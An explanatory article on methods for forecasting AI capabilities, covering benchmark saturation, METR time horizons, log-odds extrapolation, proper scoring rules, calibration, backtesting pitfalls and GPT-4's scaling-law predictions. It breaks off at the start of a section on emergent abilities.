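# Forecasting AI performance when historical data are limited and expectations change quickly: methods and their limits

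## What is being forecast and why the record is short

Forecasting AI performance means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date. These forecasts matter for regulation, investment and private decisions such as what to study. Most now concern large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The historical record behind these forecasts is short. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, compiles a widely used data series that begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019.

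### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that anyone can check later has a target, a measure, a date and a probability. The target is an ability, such as answering expert questions across academic fields, and the measure turns that ability into a number. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster had given a 60% chance that by April 2026 some AI system would score at least 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test with questions from chemistry to law. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the best score as 13.4% at the test's release and 44.7% in April 2026, so the event happened.

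Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The frontier is the best score any system has reached by a given date. Most forecasts concern the frontier rather than a typical system's score.

When a forecast defines its measure loosely, the details left open can decide whether it comes true. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) explains that a model's score also depends on the version of the benchmark, the instructions and software around the model, the computing budget for each answer and the judge who grades it. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR ran the same tasks in two software frameworks, it estimated a time horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model in one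 and 78 minutes in the other (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

Benchmarks also cover a narrower range of work than forecasters want to predict. They tend to use self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check, and as Lee points out, much office work is nothing like that. In METR's latest round of tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even a perfectly accurate forecast of a coding benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to models' research judgment.

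### The S-shaped curve and log-odds

Percentage scores on a benchmark stay near the minimum while the tasks are far too hard, then climb quickly and flatten near the maximum as few unsolved tasks remain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores generally follow this S-shape both over time and against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Compute is attractive to forecasters because it has grown fairly steadily. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its 2025 report *AI in 2030* that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010.

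The simplest S-curve is the logistic function. If p is the share of tasks solved and t is time, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)), which rearranges to log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt.

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds. On that scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, which a forecaster can extend with ordinary regression. Near 0%, log-odds behave almost like the logarithm of the score, so each doubling is a step of about the same size. With natural logarithms, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, and a rise from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% adds the same two percentage points as the rise from 2% to 4% but is a step of only 0.20.

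The choice between percentages and log-odds can change a forecast a good deal. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 10% in a year, extending the percentages in a straight line gives 18% after another year and 26% after two. Extending the log-odds instead gives 38% and 77%. Many people who saw a score of 10% and judged that the test would stay hard for years were, in effect, extending the percentages.

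To apply the curve to real benchmarks, Epoch AI kept only the models that were plausibly the best when published, rescaled each score so that random guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one, and fitted an S-curve against the date. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, guessing earns 25%, so GPT-2's 32.4% becomes about 10%. Lee reports that around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% is 2.2 units above the midpoint in log-odds if a perfect score is possible and 3.5 if the ceiling is 93%, so a small error in the assumed ceiling causes a large error in estimated progress.

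Any choice of scale implies that certain steps are equally hard. METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

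### Why comparable measurements are scarce

Few systems reach the frontier in any year. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the fifteen models that METR counted as state of the art between February 2019 and November 2025. One dates from each of 2019, 2020 and 2022, two from 2023, and five from each of 2024 and 2025. Curves with opposite implications can fit so few points. METR fitted an exponential, while Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve whose steepest point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. They offered the S-curve to show how fragile the exponential extrapolation was, not as a forecast of their own.

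On its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects the S-curve because fitting only the left side of the curve means that tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. This is correct, but such early data also cannot rule out a nearby ceiling. Later results favored METR, as Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 METR still found some abilities improving exponentially.

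Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that systems solve nearly all the tasks and the scores no longer distinguish the strong ones. On MMLU, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and Lee thinks the differences within that range could be noise. Newer tests have often saturated faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that many tests meant to challenge models for years saturated within months.

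Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common benchmark saturation is. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. By this index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks hid them. The count of 29 can include benchmarks where the top five models have similarly low scores, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. It also depends on how heavily the analyst discounts large test sets. When Akhtar and colleagues removed their discount, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, though the ranking barely changed.

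Replacing a test that has become too easy is slow and expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long its tasks take people. Lee estimates that a single 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000, if experienced people would agree to spend weeks on it. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks the new suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's progress report for February (METR, 2026). METR has since added far longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

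Replacing or revising a benchmark breaks the series. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, but a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other. METR kept most of its old tasks when it enlarged its task set, and the results still changed. It re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier series, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change mainly to a different mix of tasks.

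Much of what developers know stays private. Many companies no longer disclose training compute, and they build and test models before the public sees them. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and it does not do so for every model. In mid-2026, its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without one. Even privileged access may add little to the public record. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping competitors.

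Finally, the older data may describe a different kind of model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI regards the episode as awkward for forecasters because many researchers had expected models to gain from more computation when answering, yet the size of the jump on several benchmarks was hard to foresee from earlier results. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that has its own S-curve and multiplies the ability of the underlying model. A forecaster who accepts that view has to set aside the seven frontier models in their list that came before o1-preview, which leaves eight.

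### Costa's audit of the public record

Fabricio Costa tried to forecast the dates of frontier milestones but concluded that the public data could not support such a forecast without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. Developers of closed systems keep the trained model to themselves, while developers of open-weight systems publish it for anyone to run.

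| Systems in the audit | Number | Compute estimate | METR time horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Forecasters who want to predict time horizons from training compute need systems for which both are known, and there are seven. A line fitted to these seven points cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or a more generous test set-up. The gaps in the compute data are also systematic. Compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample, so the relation between compute and time horizon is least known where forecasters want to extend it.

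Costa chose the 62 systems for their importance and their relevance to the intended analysis, and names four known systems that the audit leaves out. The percentages therefore describe only this sample. The selection probably explains part of the zero in the open-weight row. METR's log of updates records measurements of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but the audit took its horizons only from version 1.1 of METR's suite. A broader count might find a few more matches, but hardly enough to change the conclusion, since the missing compute figures are those of closed systems at the frontier.

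The sources, like the gaps, are concentrated. Of the 71 quantitative observations in the audit, 52 come from METR's time-horizon program. Costa calculates the effective number of sources as the inverse of the sum of the squared shares, which gives 1.85. Observations from one program share tasks, graders and statistical choices, so they also share errors. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% while changing those for earlier models less. This one correction changed the slope of the whole series, which could not have happened if the 52 measurements were independent.

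### Joining an old test to a new one

If enough systems have taken both versions of a benchmark, an analyst can estimate how the two sets of scores relate. Costa puts both scores on a suitable scale and fits a line, new score = α + β × old score. When β equals 1, the new version shifts every score by the same amount. A constant shift on a logarithmic scale multiplies the underlying scores by a constant, so growth rates stay the same and the two series can be joined. Any other β stretches or compresses the scale, so the measured growth rate depends on which version is used.

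For the seven systems with results on both versions of METR's suite, Costa finds a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A tenfold rise on the old version corresponds to roughly a sixteenfold rise on the new one. This difference in scale alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, which accounts for most of the drop to the 131 days that METR obtained. Anyone who placed new results after old ones without adjustment would mistake part of the difference in scale for faster progress.

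Costa's second comparison, between MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, uses six systems, and the estimate of β depends on the scale. It is 0.976 on log-odds, which is close to a pure shift, but 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on logarithms of the scores. Log-odds suit bounded scores better, but that does not establish that the two tests measure the same thing. MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its questions, answer options and the reasoning required.

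The near-perfect 0.976 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only six or seven systems. Costa calculates that a comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if β differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion equally reliably would take 23 shared systems for the MMLU pair and 31 for the METR pair, because the uncertainty of a slope shrinks only with about the square root of the number of systems. These figures assume the same noise and spread of scores, so a panel chosen to cover the whole range from weak to strong could manage with fewer. Still, METR's list of frontier models over nearly seven years had only fifteen entries, so a developer of a new test who wants a sound link has to run many older, weaker systems on it while they are still available.

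### Scarce data and moving beliefs

People often conflate two difficulties in forecasting AI. Data about the systems are scarce, and forecasters keep changing their opinions. More shared tests and disclosure would ease the first difficulty. The second arises even when every measurement is sound, because beliefs change before a question resolves, meaning before its stated rule settles the answer.

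Expectations changed quickly in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic on the 5th. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, added that the report had moved many people towards earlier dates. A week later, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) described a strong shift of the same kind, for two reasons: AI was already better at AI research than Davidson had realized, and it was improving faster.

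The forecasters were predicting the full automation of AI research, which had not happened, and no deadline for it had passed. Forecasts ought to change with new evidence, so the shift is not a sign of carelessness, and it does not prove the earlier forecasts wrong. Someone who moves from 20% to 50% in November may move back in February. Only the outcome can show which figure was better, and only if someone recorded both with their dates.

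## How forecasts of AI progress are scored

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, so analysts can compare forecasters over many questions. Weather services needed such rules long before anyone forecast AI, but under their early scoring schemes, forecasters could often earn a better score by announcing something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a formula that removes this incentive.

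### Probabilities of events

Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two usual scores are

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −log p if the event happens, and −log(1 − p) if it does not.

Both scores are penalties, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, uses the same convention. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the signs and treats scores as rewards. Brier's original 1950 formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as modern ones.

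Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass some test by a deadline, and another gives 40%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

If a system passes, the forecaster who gave 40% gets better Brier and log scores than the one who gave 10%, but that alone does not make 40% the better forecast. If the true chance was 10%, forecasts of 10% would average a Brier score of 0.09 over many such events, and forecasts of 40% would average 0.18. When the system passes, the two log scores differ by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, because one forecaster thought passing was four times as likely. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the sum of these differences over many questions equals the logarithm of the Bayes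 factor, a standard measure of how strongly data favor one model over another.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, someone who believes the probability is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p and would minimize it by announcing 100%.

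The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The log score therefore suits questions where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. But a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes a forecaster's total log score infinitely bad, regardless of their other forecasts.

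An average Brier score also depends heavily on the mix of questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on all the other questions averages 0.125. Another, who answers 5% for every rare event but cuts the average on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better score of about 0.10. Averages are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions. This matters in AI surveys such as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which lets respondents skip any question.

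### Forecasts of a number

Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. Forecasters can express their uncertainty through quantiles. The 90% quantile is the value that they think the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, and the 50% quantile is the median. If r is the forecast for the quantile at level τ and x is the outcome, the quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is

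τ(x − r) if x is above r, and (1 − τ)(r − x) if x is below r.

A forecast of the 90% quantile receives a penalty of 0.9 for each point the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each point the outcome is below it. Because the first penalty is nine times the second, the expected penalty is lowest when the outcome has a one in ten chance of being higher than the forecast.

Take two forecasters with the same median for an invented benchmark. Each total in the table adds the losses for the three quantiles.

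| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Loss if the outcome is 57% | Loss if the outcome is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 55% | 75% | 1.7 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 4.5 | 3.0 + 7.5 + 0.5 = 11.0 |
| Confident | 50% | 55% | 60% | 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 2.0 | 2.0 + 7.5 + 9.0 = 18.5 |

The narrow range scores better when the outcome falls inside it and much worse when the outcome falls ten points outside. Comparing only the medians would not show this difference.

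The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is twice the average of the loss over every possible quantile. For a single-number forecast, it is the distance between that number and the outcome. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) approximate the CRPS from five quantiles in a test where language models forecast the course of a computer strategy game. Of the nine models they compared most closely, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score on yes-or-no questions and o3 had the best CRPS on numerical ones. A ranking of forecasters may therefore depend on the form of the questions.

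Losses in percentage points are hard to compare between benchmarks, so it helps to restate them as time. Suppose the best score on the invented benchmark was 30% in January and 70% at the end of December. A forecast of 55% for December was 15 points too low. If the frontier had already passed 55% in mid-August, the forecaster expected progress about four and a half months later than it came. For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, the formula is

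error in months = doubling time × log₂(outcome / forecast).

If the doubling time is four months and the outcome is 10 hours, a forecaster who predicted 5 hours expected progress four months too late. A negative number of months means the forecaster expected progress too early.

Near the top of a benchmark, the size of a forecast's error in months depends on whether scores are measured in percentage points or log-odds. If a forecaster says 93% and the outcome is 95%, the error at the invented benchmark's average pace for the year is 0.6 months in percentage points and 2.5 months in log-odds. The best score also rises in jumps. If one new model raises it from 50% to 65% in a day, forecasts of 51% and 64% convert to the same date.

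### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To check this, an analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities and counts how many of the events happened. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

A small group of forecasts provides little evidence about whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 independent events a 70% chance each, 14 will happen on average, but anything from 10 to 18 (50% to 90%) is unremarkable. Estimating how often such events happen to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 80 questions at that one probability, and getting within five points takes more than 300. A survey with a dozen questions about AI can expose gross overconfidence, but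 it cannot show that anyone is well calibrated.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with the election of a pope from 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone else gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favorites won, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated despite knowing more. The informed forecaster still does better on proper scores, where lower is better, with a Brier score about 14% lower and a log score about 43% lower.

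### Benchmarks that rise together

Suppose that a forecaster predicts five benchmarks and all five scores come out higher than expected. It is tempting to count five errors, but a single strong model may have raised all five. If the errors have equal variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The same average from m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

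m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When forecast errors on n benchmarks have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence of a forecaster's accuracy as m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With n = 5 and ρ = 0.7, m is 5/3.8, or about 1.3, so five good predictions are worth little more than one. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps, since m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.4.

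The value of 0.7 is plausible for benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. These figures measure how similarly benchmarks rank models, but the formula uses the correlation between forecast errors. Newer models outscore older ones on almost any test, which raises the rank correlation. Forecasters who already expected that general improvement may make less correlated errors. If ρ were 0.3, five benchmarks would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones.

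Correlated questions also reward gambling. Imagine ten questions that will all resolve yes if a new training method works and all resolve no if it fails, with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and is certain to average 0.25 on the Brier score, where lower is better. A gambler who answers 100% on every question has an even chance of averaging 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is worse, at 0.5, but in a large contest some gambler will probably get a perfect score and win. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend tests over several separate periods, so that one lucky bet cannot decide all the results.

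### Comparison with simple rivals

Whether a score is good depends on how easy the questions were. Analysts measure this by scoring a simple rival on the same questions and calculating

skill = 1 − (forecaster's loss / rival's loss).

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the rival forecast and negative for one who does worse. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, in which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale, and a rival forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42, so the skill was 0.55. The rival was hard to beat because it used the actual frequency of rain, which nobody knew in advance.

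Weather forecasts are usually compared with the long-run average for the season. AI has no such average, so the natural baselines are no change and a continued trend. Suppose the best score on the invented benchmark rose from 8% to 30% in a year. A forecaster now predicts 65% for the end of the following year, and the actual score is 70%, an error of 5 points.

| Rival | Rival's forecast | Rival's error | Forecaster's skill |
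|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 40 points | 0.88 |
| Trend in percentages | 52% | 18 points | 0.72 |
| Trend in log-odds | 68% | 2 points | −1.5 |

A forecast of no change is easy to beat because the best score on a fixed test cannot fall. A forecaster can do much better than that and still do worse than a straight line drawn through the log-odds of past scores. The trend is a more demanding comparison, but an analyst has to choose its scale before the outcome is known, or the result will depend on that choice.

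A forecaster with small errors on every question may still be repeating the trend line, which earns a skill score of zero. Such forecasts can be useful to a reader who would not have extrapolated the trend, but they are not evidence of judgment beyond extrapolation. Questions on which the forecaster and the trend disagree are a better test of that judgment. If the outcomes are usually closer to the forecasts than to the trend, the forecaster's judgment adds information, and it is most valuable when a trend breaks.

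Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, lists them among the improper rules that people still use. Suppose a contest pays out on the ratio of Brier scores for one question, and a forecaster believes 40% while the rival says 10%. If the event does not happen, the rival's loss is only 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's loss by 100. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting under 1%. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from such distortion fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. An organizer with few questions can avoid the problem by subtracting the rival's score instead of dividing by it.

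### Backtests and how they mislead

Forecasts can take years to resolve, but a backtest can score a forecasting method immediately. The analyst picks a past date, fits the method to earlier data, uses it to forecast later results, and compares those forecasts with what happened. Repeating this from several dates gives more comparisons, though they overlap and are not independent.

Later information can leak into a backtest, for example through revisions to a data series. METR corrected its data in March 2026, so a backtest that starts in January 2026 but uses today's file relies on numbers that nobody had in January. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem in finance, where many databases hold Enron's earnings for 1998 to 2001 only as the company restated them in 2002. A sound backtest needs the data as they stood on the date of the simulated forecast.

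Leaks of later information are harder to prevent when the forecaster is a language model that searches the web. Restricting the search by date is not enough, because pages can be edited without a change to their listed date, and today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable, so they treat its release date as the safe limit.

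The choice of questions can give away answers too. If a test made in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could similarly deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

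Knowledge of past outcomes can also leak into a statistical method through the person who designs it. An analyst who chooses an S-curve in 2026 already knows how benchmark scores rose in 2024 and 2025. Trying many methods makes the problem worse. If each of 20 worthless methods has a 5% chance of looking impressive, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look impressive. Reporting only that one would present a lucky result as evidence that the method works.

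Backtests may suffer from survivorship bias in the choice of benchmarks. Researchers keep running and reporting tests on which models improve, while tests on which scores barely move can drop out of use. A database assembled afterwards then contains too many smooth rises, which makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it was. To reduce this bias, the analyst should list the benchmarks that were available on the starting date, including any that people later abandoned. The analyst still knows what happened after that date, so a forecast recorded before the outcome is stronger evidence than any backtest.

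### Questions that do not resolve cleanly

A forecast can be scored only if someone can establish the outcome. In AI this is often impossible because companies and researchers keep changing what forecasters agreed to measure. A survey by the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report higher levels of risk from its models by the end of 2025, in four categories that the company used at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scheme and dropped persuasion as a category. In *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), AI Digest expected the questions on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to end as ambiguous. But in the final results, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, only the persuasion question was void, and the other resolved yes. A forecaster who had given that second question a 30% chance of yes would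 have received a Brier score of 0.49 on it instead of no score.

A test can also reach its ceiling before the forecasting question closes. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is too wide to settle whether the model's time horizon exceeds 24 hours.

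The ceiling may also lie well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, and its best score had stalled near 81%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Those make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the problems or solutions in training might struggle to exceed 84%. Some models had seen them, because both had leaked into their training data. The accuracy of forecasts near 90% therefore depended on flaws and leaks as well as on programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same, so forecasting questions about later years may lose their main source.

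Sometimes nobody publishes the result needed to score a forecast. The survey asked for the best score on seven research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven settled the question, but Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. Results can also arrive late. Epoch AI raised the final score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the error of a 60% forecast. The starting point may also be wrong. The survey gave 35% as the existing best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, because its organizers did not know of a government evaluation that had found 45%.

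Scores also depend on how hard evaluators work to get the best performance from a model. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a science test, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the gap to different settings. METR chooses the surrounding software separately for each model and checks whether the model had enough computation. This is fairer than using one set-up for every model, but better preparation may account for part of a measured improvement. The number of attempts matters even more. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five. AI Digest refused to count a 71.7% score for o3 on SWE-bench Verified because the model was allowed five attempts.

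Wrongly resolved questions distort scores and give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated way of resolving questions. If 3% of answers are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who is certain of an event gets the best expected log score by stating 97%, because the score depends on the recorded answer. Canceling doubtful questions can also bias scores. If organizers cancel questions because models have reached the top of a test's scale, they remove cases of fast progress, and forecasters who expected slow progress will look better than they should.

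## From small tests to large ones: GPT-4's training and rare failures

A developer with little historical data can sometimes run small trials and extrapolate from the results. This kind of forecast predicts what will happen at a given amount of computation or use, rather than by a given date. OpenAI used small training runs to predict how GPT-4 would perform. Researchers at Anthropic later used small safety tests to predict how badly a model would fail when it received hundreds of times as many requests.

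### GPT-4's training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log p, the same penalty a forecaster receives under the logarithmic score. Training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text.

As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the company trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted a power law to their results:

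L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is training compute and b is negative. The constant c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, since no model could predict every next word with certainty. Subtracting c and taking logarithms gives a straight line, log(L − c) = log a + b log C. GPT-4's loss was extrapolated from small models that each used at most 1/10,000 of its compute.

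The constant c matters a great deal over such a distance. Suppose a run with a millionth of the final compute has a loss of 2.79, a run with a ten-thousandth has a loss of 2.20, and the true values of b and c are −0.1 and 1.2. The full-size model will then reach 1.60. A forecaster who leaves out c and draws a straight line through the logarithms of the two losses will predict 1.37.

OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used no partial results from it. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. In the published graph, GPT-4's final loss lies almost exactly on the predicted curve. OpenAI called the accuracy high but did not report the size of the error or the fitted constants, and it showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

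### The coding problems

OpenAI's second forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark on which models write short Python programs. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. Using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k).

The law needs at least one success on every problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published graph, and almost as accurate for four of the other five. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

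OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended, which makes them stronger evidence than a backtest. But it published them only together with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had registered others that failed. It also predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, whereas benchmarks usually report the average pass rate itself. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. Grouping problems of similar difficulty narrows this gap.

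On one task that OpenAI describes, a forecaster who extrapolated from smaller models would have got even the direction of change wrong. The task, Hindsight Neglect, requires a model to judge whether a gamble was worth taking given the odds, in cases where the outcome suggests the wrong answer. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

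### Why loss is easier to predict than skills

Loss is an average over a very large number of tokens, which keeps random noise small, and a slightly better prediction of any token lowers the loss a little. Training reduces the loss directly, while skills such as programming improve as a by-product.

Many skills require a long series of correct steps. If each step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, a ten-step answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

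| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in complete answers, and earlier progress may not show up in test scores. A model with 50% accuracy per step gets a ten-step answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 such questions. At 60% per step, it is six times as likely to get each answer right but still scores zero on more than half of such tests.

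Logarithms undo the distortion, because the log of p¹⁰ is ten times the log of p. If the loss per step follows a power law with no floor, the negative log of the success rate follows the same law multiplied by ten. The curve for HumanEval has this form. But real errors are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a question gets many steps wrong at once, and a model that checks its work can fix a mistake.

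### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, forecasters cannot predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from tests of smaller models.

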